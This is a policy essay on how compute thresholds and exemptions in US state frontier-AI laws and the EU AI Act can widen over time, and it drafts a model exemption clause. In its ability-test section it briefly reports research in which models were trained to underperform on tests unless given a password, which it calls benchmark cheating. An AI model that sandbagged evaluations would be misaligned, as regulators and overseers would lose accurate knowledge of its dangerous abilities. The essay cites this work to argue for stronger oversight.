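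The largest training runs grew about four- to fivefold a year through 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them. At the end of that year, its database contained about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch had found more than 30 above 10^25, and xAI's Grok 3 had probably passed 10^26. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

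These figures are estimates, because most leading developers do not publish how much computing they use. New York and Illinois will soon publish lists of registered large frontier developers, which will give an official count of companies but not of models.

The exemption therefore shrinks as training runs grow, even if legislators never vote to change it. By 2028, a company with a middling model could have the same duties as the leading developer. It could fairly complain if legislators meant to cover only frontier models.

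Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of *e* each year. After *t* years, a model just under a threshold of *L* FLOP matches one that would have needed *L* × *e*^*t* FLOP at the start. If *e* is 3, the multiple after three years is 27, so a developer could stay just below 10^26 FLOP and build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP three years earlier.

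Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

| Time for the needed computing to halve | *e* | Ability of the strongest exempt model after three years, as a multiple of the line | FLOP then needed to match an original 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
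| 14 months | 1.8 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 147 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

On the middle estimate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 three years later. The data stop in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to dangerous skills. Progress could easily be faster now. If *e* were 10, the multiple after three years would be 1,000.

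Both effects can happen at once. Suppose the largest training run today takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and *e* is 3. In three years the largest run would be 320 times the state line, and many more models would be above it. But after about a year and a half, a developer could match today's best model while staying just below the line (3^1.5 ≈ 5).

Whether this makes people less safe depends on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is abilities that nobody has faced before, the newest and largest models matter most, and a fixed threshold will keep covering them. Governments and companies will also have some time to prepare before smaller models catch up. But if the main danger is a specific ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, a model with that ability will be just as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, and many more developers will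 be able to build one. In that case, the laws could cover a smaller share of the total risk even while they cover more models.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

Like the workshop owners, the companies that the line newly covers are more likely to complain than the people at risk from exempt models. If legislators respond by raising the line tenfold, they will exempt those companies again, but in the example with *e* equal to 3, the strongest exempt model after three years would be 270 times the original line instead of 27.

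### Ability that the count misses

A developer can also make a model stronger in ways that add little or nothing to its counted training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of these and proposes a remedy for each. It predates the three state laws and discusses the EU Act and a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

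| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy | What the state laws do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None; it adds ability with extra training | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training | Count all of the developer's fine-tuning |
| Distillation: training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the stronger one is covered, or make the line 10 times lower | Do not mention it |
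| Expansion: enlarging a trained model and training the new parts | 20% to 76% | Lower the line to between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 | Probably count the extra training, but not the saving |
| More computing each time someone uses the model | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per request | Add an equivalent amount to the training count | Ignore it |

The 15% limit comes from a standard formula that relates training compute to a model's errors. About 14.4% more compute reduces the errors by 2%, which is roughly the smallest improvement researchers can distinguish from noise. The limit would exempt the many people who make minor adjustments. At the end of 2024, one website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

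But small amounts of fine-tuning sometimes matter. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge research in which extra training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks. The states count all fine-tuning, which is simpler and harder to evade. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10% in fine-tuning, for a total of 1.045 × 10^26. The states' laws would cover the model, but a rule that ignored fine-tuning below 15% would exempt it.

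Distillation is a larger gap. A company could train a very strong model, never release it, and use its answers to train a cheaper one to sell. In the three states, the unreleased model would still be a frontier model, so the company would have to report incidents involving it and, if the company is large enough, assess its internal use. But the model that customers use could fall below the threshold and need no public report.

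New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to train. Legislators dropped that clause when they aligned the law with California's. The exemption therefore widened before the law took effect, as some of the EU's exemptions did.

The tenfold saving may be too large to base a remedy on, though. It comes partly from the new models being smaller, and when the same research compared training costs, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing. A 60% saving is a factor of 2.5, which would put the line at 4 × 10^25 instead of 10^25. Much of the evidence also comes from small models, so the right adjustment at the frontier is uncertain. Covering every model distilled from a covered one would avoid the need for this estimate, but it could also cover a tiny translation program that learned from a large model and poses no special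 risk.

The computing a model does while in use is the hardest to count. Many recent models improve their answers by working through a problem at length or trying many solutions. In one illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request, but if it used 10^14, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. The possible gains are larger in mathematics and programming.

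Running a model this way is expensive, which limits how many people a company can serve, but an attacker with one valuable target may need only a few answers. The developer may not control how much computing power a user uses, especially if anyone can download the model, so a legal threshold based on that amount would be hard to apply before release. Regulators would also have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

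### Splitting a training run between companies

Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 6 × 10^25 more. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the state threshold if the count includes both companies' work. The laws do not make clear who must then comply.

California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. Neither company has used that much. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the words about what the person has used, so the second company is more likely to count there. The difference may be a drafting accident, and courts have not yet interpreted either version. The Illinois wording could also cover someone who makes a small change to a model that was already above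 the threshold. The EU's guidelines would treat the second company as a provider, because its work used more than a third as much computing as training the original model did.

A company that buys a finished model, having trained none itself, may also owe no public report when it releases that model. An early version of New York's bill passed a developer's duties to anyone who bought full rights in its model, according to the New York State Senate, but the current law has no such clause. New York does require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes.

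### Who can change the lines

California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of each kind of developer. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists another every year after that, with no end date. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. These criteria favor a compute count over a test of the model's abilities, because a company can plan its computing before training but can only guess what the finished model will be able to do.

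Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations, so California's reviews could end like the SEC's reviews of accredited investors, with the thresholds unchanged.

New York and Illinois call only for a general yearly report that may recommend changes. An earlier Illinois bill would have directed a state department to review the definitions specifically, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, but the law does not expressly allow it to change the thresholds.

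In 2024 California's legislature passed a more flexible bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold from 2027. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations *in 2024*. Under that wording, a model that used better training methods to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing would still have been covered, but developers would have had to estimate how a hypothetical 2024 model would perform. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, questioning whether a law should depend on cost and computing instead of a system's actual risks.

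The EU lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators as methods and hardware improve. Amending the threshold is faster than passing a new law, but the Commission could use this power either to cover efficient models or to exempt companies that complain about the burden.

### Safe harbors

The state laws also let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document counts as complying with California's reporting rules. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law, so even federal guidance becomes binding on a developer that chooses to follow it.

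The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. That should prevent the safe harbor from widening if federal officials loosen their standard, provided that someone in California compares the two versions. But developers do not have to send California their federal reports, so the office could lose the information it needs for its yearly summary. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it a copy.

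Illinois has the widest safe harbor of the three, because developers can use a federal standard to satisfy any part of its law that the standard matches. It also sets the strictest conditions for which standards qualify, since a standard must require independent audits as well as incident reports. Illinois officials designate the standard on a website, so they can add or remove one without the formal rulemaking that California and New York require.

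Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest risk-management guidance for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar recognized framework. Using the latest version keeps the defense up to date, but it also means the defense would widen immediately, without a vote by the Texas legislature, if NIST weakened its guidance.

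The European Commission endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025. Providers can use it to show that they meet their legal duties until formal standards exist. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused. Providers that do not sign have the same duties and have to show compliance some other way.

### Attempts to override state law

A federal law that canceled the state laws and put little in their place would be the largest possible exemption, because it would release every covered developer at once, whatever its compute or revenue. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

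President Trump tried another route that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that the order also gave the Federal Trade Commission a role in opposing laws like New York's. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges or Congress.

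Supporters of a federal law argue that AI companies operate nationally and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. This argument is weaker against these three laws because their main definitions are nearly identical, though some requirements differ, such as Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A single federal standard could be an improvement if it covered at least as much. Federal definitions could also influence California's, because the state's Department of Technology must align the definitions it recommends with federal ones as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

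Illinois has settled the same question within the state by barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. New York has kept preparing for its law to take effect in January. On November 17, 2026, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, and the state had already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

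## How could an AI safety exemption be written to resist expansion?

Suppose a state passes a law that requires the developer of any general-purpose AI model to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a summary of the results, and report serious incidents. University researchers object, so a legislator adds an exemption: "This Act does not apply to models developed for research." The exemption is reasonable, but companies could stretch it in many of the ways they have stretched American exemptions. Legislators could make it harder to stretch by adding one safeguard at a time.

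### A test of harm

A developer chooses whether to call its work research. Yew and colleagues point out that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. An AI company could similarly call its strongest model research as long as only its own engineers used it. An exemption for models "developed for" research also depends only on a model's origin, so a model that students trained for a thesis would stay exempt after a company bought it and put it on a million phones.

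Legislators want to spare research models because most of them could do little damage. The clause should make that reason the condition:

> (a) A developer need not test a model under this Act or publish results if the expected harm from the model's misuse, theft or malfunction is slight. Expected harm depends on both the size of the possible harm and its likelihood. This exemption is meant to avoid tests that would reveal no serious danger, and officials and courts shall read it accordingly.

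If the clause mentioned only the likelihood of harm, it would repeat the mistake in the offshore drilling exclusion, since almost every well was safe. The clause lifts only the duties to test and publish, so the developer must still report incidents.

The last sentence of the clause is a purpose statement, as recommended in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about laws whose wording stops serving their purpose. The article concedes that there is little evidence on whether such statements work.

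A harm test is also vague. *Can we rely on law*, a forum post, contrasts precise rules with open standards, which discourage people from inventing edge cases but give little guidance to people acting in good faith. A graduate student cannot easily estimate the expected harm from a language model, so the exemption also needs a numerical threshold.

### Public notice

American food companies can declare an ingredient safe without telling anyone, and so far the model clause would let AI developers do the same.

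> (b) The exemption begins when the developer files a notice in a public register. In the notice, the developer identifies itself and the model, states who can use the model and how much computing went into it, and explains why the expected harm is slight.

The word "begins" matters because, as Coglianese and colleagues describe, agencies have a strong reason to publish new duties but not exemptions. An agency generally cannot enforce a duty it has kept secret, but an unpublished exemption works as well as a published one. The researchers found information online about only 47% of a sample of regulations that let agencies grant waivers. Under the model clause, a developer that files no notice has no exemption.

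Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments need registers of frontier models as a basic tool for making and applying rules. The model clause would extend registration to models that are exempt.

### A limit that counts everything

A compute threshold would give the graduate student a clear answer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using one as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it.

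> (c) A model does not qualify if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to make it. The agency shall presume that the expected harm from a model at or below this limit is slight, unless paragraph (d) applies. The total includes operations used in discarded training runs, in work by affiliates and partners, and in training any model whose output helped to train this one. It excludes operations used for work that only reduces the model's dangers and for resources that other people publish free of charge, but includes those used for resources that the developer or an affiliate published in the six months before work began.

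The limit of 10^25 matches the EU's line for systemic risk, but legislators could choose another figure. Most of the counting rules come from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). The paper cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but omitted the cost of a stronger model that had helped to train it. The paper's rules exclude safety work, such as removing child sexual abuse material from the training data, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it.

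The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended counting only the training run that produced the final model. Suppose a developer trains five versions with 4 × 10^24 operations each and keeps the best. The Forum's method would count 4 × 10^24 operations and exempt the model, while the model clause would count 2 × 10^25 and cover it. The full count probably overstates the danger, because the four discarded runs do not make the final model five times as capable. But under the Forum's method, a developer could easily relabel useful work as a failed experiment, and regulators would struggle to detect this.

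### An ability test that overrides size

Better training methods let developers build increasingly capable models under a fixed limit, so the exemption also needs a test of what a model can do.

> (d) No model qualifies, whatever its size, if it can do any of the following, or if someone could easily modify it to do so: substantially help a person without special training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; break into well-defended computer systems with little human help; or evade human control. The agency may test any model in the register.

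The list resembles one in President Biden's now-revoked 2023 executive order on AI, which also covered models that someone could easily modify. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a test based on a model's abilities should stay accurate as training methods improve, but that abilities are harder to measure than computing power.

A developer could also cheat. Yew and colleagues warn of "benchmark shopping", in which a company publishes only the test results that make its model look weak. They also describe how researchers trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude to perform at chosen levels on a test when given a password, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during inspections. The agency should therefore choose the tests and run some of them itself.

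### Suspension after an incident

FDA can withdraw the exemption for a type of medical software that proves dangerous, but it needs a formal finding first and does not seem to have used the power. The model clause reverses the order:

> (e) The developer shall report within 72 hours any incident in which the model contributes to a death, a serious injury or a loss of human control. The exemption then stops applying to that model, and to every model the developer has built from it, until the agency publishes its reasons for restoring the exemption.

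If the agency is slow, the developer stays under the full law. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that California's and New York's laws already require incident reports, so those states would have a way to learn of incidents. Developers may hide incidents to keep their exemptions, so hiding one should have much worse consequences than reporting it, for example a large fine and a five-year ban on claiming the exemption.

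### Expiry

> (f) This section expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. Six months before the expiration date, the agency shall publish an audit of a random sample of registered models that compares what each developer predicted with what happened.

Three years is short, but rules about computing can become outdated quickly. In 1991, the US government defined a supercomputer, for export controls, as one that could do more than 195 million operations a second. By the end of 2000 it had raised that threshold about 436-fold, to 85 billion, with three increases that year. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers to outperform most restricted ones, but the government kept the same measure of performance until 2006.

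*The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a box to tick. Auditing a random sample of notices would give legislators facts that an agency could not get by rereading its own rules. If auditors checked 100 notices and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all notices were wrong (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). They should also check extra models near the limit, because a random sample could easily miss the one model that could do great damage.

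### Equal treatment for widening and narrowing

In 2005, the Bureau of Land Management loosened its rules on oil and gas exclusions by memo. When it later tried to tighten them by memo, a judge blocked the attempt. Coglianese and colleagues recommend that the law treat imposing and lifting duties the same way wherever possible.

> (g) The agency may raise or lower the computing limit, and may add abilities to the list or remove them. Before each change, it shall publish its evidence and take comments for 60 days. In an emergency, it may make a change immediately, but the change lasts only 90 days and the agency may not renew it.

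The words "may raise or lower" show judges that the agency has the explicit permission it needs to change a number. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that the legal term "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and a court deferred to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that the department would be less likely to win today, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

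Emergency rule changes can close workarounds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit within the limits. A year later the department restricted the redesigned chips too, without the usual waiting period.

Making an exemption equally hard to widen and narrow seems the better default, because if widening were much harder, the agency would be slow to correct a limit that was too strict. Some people would make widening harder because a mistaken exemption could kill people, while a mistaken duty usually costs money. That is reasonable for the worst dangers.

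### No borrowing without evidence

The Department of Homeland Security avoided its own one-acre limit on new pipelines by adopting another agency's exclusion. A transport regulator might similarly copy the 10^25 limit to exempt the software that steers trucks, even though small models can cause crashes as easily as large ones.

> (h) Another agency may adopt this exemption only after it publishes evidence about the activities that it regulates and takes comments.

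This binds only agencies within the state. Other legislatures can copy the clause without any evidence, much as Illinois used California's law as a template.

### How good is the evidence?

Some of these devices have a record elsewhere, and others rest on reasoning alone.

| Device | Support |
|---|---|
| Test of harm | Some evidence: courts have applied a similar condition to the farming exemption for wetlands |
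| Public notice | Indirect evidence: disclosed trades let researchers spot abuse of executives' trading plans |
| Counting affiliates and linked training runs | Some evidence for affiliates, since EU subsidy rules count linked firms together; reasoning alone for training runs |
| Ability test | Reasoning alone |
| Suspension after an incident | Reasoning alone for an automatic version |
| Expiry | Mixed evidence: it probably helped to narrow one wetland permit, but most renewals are routine |
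| Equal treatment | Good evidence that the imbalance exists, but none on whether this would fix it |
| No borrowing | Good evidence that agencies borrow, but little on whether it causes harm |

Nobody has tested the eight devices together. They could interfere with one another, for example if the threat of suspension made developers write vaguer notices.

### Four cases

A university group uses 2 × 10^23 operations, one-fiftieth of the limit, to train a model that summarizes medical records, and publishes it with a paper. Under the model clause, the group files a short notice and does not have to run any tests.

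The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether researchers can publish a model under its exemption for scientific research. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Position*, argue that the exemption covers a model that researchers use themselves or hand to a partner, but not its publication. Uploading a model to a public website, as major AI conferences encourage, could therefore subject researchers to duties meant for manufacturers. One reply is that academic publishing is not a "commercial activity", but Wernick and Meding doubt this because the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights and covers public bodies. The model clause avoids the dispute because it does not depend on whether publishing counts as research.

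The model clause may deny the exemption to too much security research. Some laboratories build AI agents that attack computer systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that the EU's research exemption lets them build such prototypes. Under the model clause, an agent that can break into well-defended systems would lose its exemption regardless of its size. That is probably right, but officials would have to interpret "well-defended" sensibly, or students whose agents can solve only textbook exercises would lose the exemption too.

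A company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and never releases it, but its engineers use it to write code and design the next model. The original one-sentence exemption would probably have covered this as research. Under the model clause, the company has to test the model and publish a summary, because training used 40 times the limit.

Enforcement is the weak point because outsiders may never learn that the model exists. Whistleblower protection, which California and New York already provide, matters more here than the wording of the exemption. The clause may also be too burdensome for a company with a small internal model, which would have to reveal an unreleased product in a public register to be exempt from testing it.

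Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to distill a small model from its own larger one, which took 6 × 10^25, by training it on the larger model's answers. The small model would be exempt on its own, but the combined total is about six times the limit, so the company has to test the small model. A fixed allowance for distillation would be hard to set because the savings vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one small model that took one-fiftieth of the computing of the model it learned from, a far larger saving than in their other examples.

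Legislators could let a model over the limit qualify for the exemption if a laboratory chosen by the agency finds that it has none of the listed abilities. This would spare harmless distilled models, such as a small translation program.

The clause also misses some distilled models. If the company distilled its model from a rival's freely downloadable one, it would count only its own 2 × 10^24 operations, because the clause excludes free resources, and only the ability test would protect the public.

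If a company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^24 operations, the model is exempt once the company files a notice. Suspending the exemption after an incident would do little good, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, the clause should require 30 days between notice and release so that the agency has time to run its tests.

Someone else may also modify the AI model and cause the incident. A model bill on liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, defines a "substantial alteration" as a change by someone else that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that caused the harm. Under a similar test, the original developer would keep its exemption after an unforeseeable modification, but would lose it if someone had merely removed the model's safeguards, which is easy to foresee.

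The six-month rule has a gap too. The company could publish its model in January, start training it further in August with another 9 × 10^24 operations, and count only the new work, though the real total would be 1.8 × 10^25, well over the limit. Casper and colleagues exclude free resources partly because the computing behind them is hard to trace, but a company knows how much it used to train its own model. The clause should count the computing behind a developer's own releases, however old they are.

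### Other ways to draw the line

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of setting limits on models. American law regulates insurers and financial firms this way. The approach would cover the unreleased model above without any dispute about its size. But it could miss a start-up with a dangerous model, and it would still need a definition of a large company.

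*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests defining the regulated class partly by what officials do not yet know. US chemical law similarly treats a substance as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. An AI model would become exempt once officials understood it well enough. This would be a principled way to let an exemption grow, though someone would have to decide what counts as understanding a model.

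The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wants the definition to follow the most advanced models, so that the law covers only a few. That would keep the burden from spreading to developers of less advanced models. It would also exempt the strongest models as soon as better ones appeared, even if the older ones could still help someone make a weapon.

Another objection is that a model's size has little to do with everyday harm. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* notes that bias, unreliability and disinformation often come from models far below the usual size limits. The model clause would exempt a small, biased hiring tool from testing for dangerous abilities, which is reasonable if another law covers hiring software.

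### Safe harbors

A safe harbor raises different questions because a firm must meet a standard to qualify. The most important are who sets the standard, how well it holds up over time, and what a firm gets for meeting it.

Industry could set the standard, since companies know the technology best, but they might agree on whatever they already do. American courts have long been wary of letting an industry's habits define reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners did not supply radios. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the case as a reason to think courts may demand reasonable care from AI companies even when common practice falls short of it.

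*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbor for companies that join a private oversight scheme. Private overseers might know more than an agency and move faster. But if companies can choose their overseers, the overseers have a reason to be lenient, so each standard should need a public agency's approval.

A standard that depends on one technology can become useless within a few years. In 1992 Congress protected people who copied music at home from lawsuits, in return for royalties on digital recorders. Congress designed the law for digital tape machines and left out computer hard drives. A court later ruled that no royalties were due on an early MP3 player, and the scheme was obsolete within six years. An AI safe harbor should therefore name a dated version of a standard and lapse after a year or two unless the agency approves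 a new version.

The private governance proposal would fully protect participating companies against injury lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, but it also describes weaker options. The protection could stop above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or be replaced by a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

A presumption seems better for safety than full protection. Suppose a company meets the standard but finds a flaw the standard missed. The flaw has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage, an expected cost of $5 million, and fixing it would cost $1 million. With full protection, the company saves $1 million by doing nothing. With a presumption, it has a financial reason to fix the flaw if it thinks victims would have more than a 20% chance of winning (0.2 × $5 million = $1 million). However, a presumption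 offers companies less certainty, so fewer might join the scheme.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes another kind of safe harbor, which reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith violations. Such a safe harbor could help the model clause, because the clause's suspension rule depends on developers reporting incidents.

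### Objections

No wording can stop a later legislature from replacing an exemption entirely. In California's SB 1047, legislators replaced the early draft's performance test with a $100 million cost condition before the bill reached the governor. If computing had become four times cheaper, a model would have needed about 4 × 10^26 operations to meet that condition and be covered, and the agency could not have changed the cost figure.

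But a clause can bind agencies, which generally cannot override a statutory definition. It can also make it harder for legislators to widen an exemption quietly, because they have to vote in public with an audit available to them.

Rigid legal text often becomes outdated. In 2011 Nevada passed a law on driverless cars whose definition also covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and legislators had to repeal and replace it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) warns that numerical limits are at particular risk of becoming obsolete, but defends using them to keep laws narrow. The model clause lets the agency change the limit and the list of abilities, but not the counting rules or the purpose. That division could be wrong, because if developers stopped using anything like today's training runs, the counting rules would need to change first,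 and only the legislature could change them.

**Strict exemptions burden small firms and increase pressure for larger exemptions.** Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. The model clause would cost a firm below the limit much less, because the firm only has to file a notice and keep a count. A run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024, so a firm at the limit would have spent roughly $10 million on computing and could probably afford some tests. This argument will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

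A stronger objection is that a narrow exemption creates pressure for a larger one. The EU wrote a narrow research exemption, and Wernick and Meding now want it to revise the Act or issue binding guidance on publishing. Their request is moderate. They want universities that must comply to have the same privileges as small firms, and they warn against letting companies use an academic exemption to escape their duties. But a less careful campaign could use sympathy for the same researchers to win an exemption for everyone. The best protection is probably to give universities a simple, generous route from the start, as the presumption for small models does.

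**Registers need staff to read them.** Suppose developers file 2,000 notices a year. If officials spend an hour on each notice and 40 hours on each of 100 audits, the work takes 6,000 hours a year, or between three and four full-time employees. These employees would need to be good at testing AI models, and companies would pay them far more. Coglianese and colleagues stress that agencies need time and money to lift duties carefully, as well as to impose them.

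Journalists, researchers and rival companies could read the register too, but they could not test a model that stays inside a company. One remedy is to make renewal of the exemption by the legislature depend on the audit, which would give developers who want to keep the exemption a reason to lobby for the agency's budget. A later legislature could still renew the exemption without an audit.
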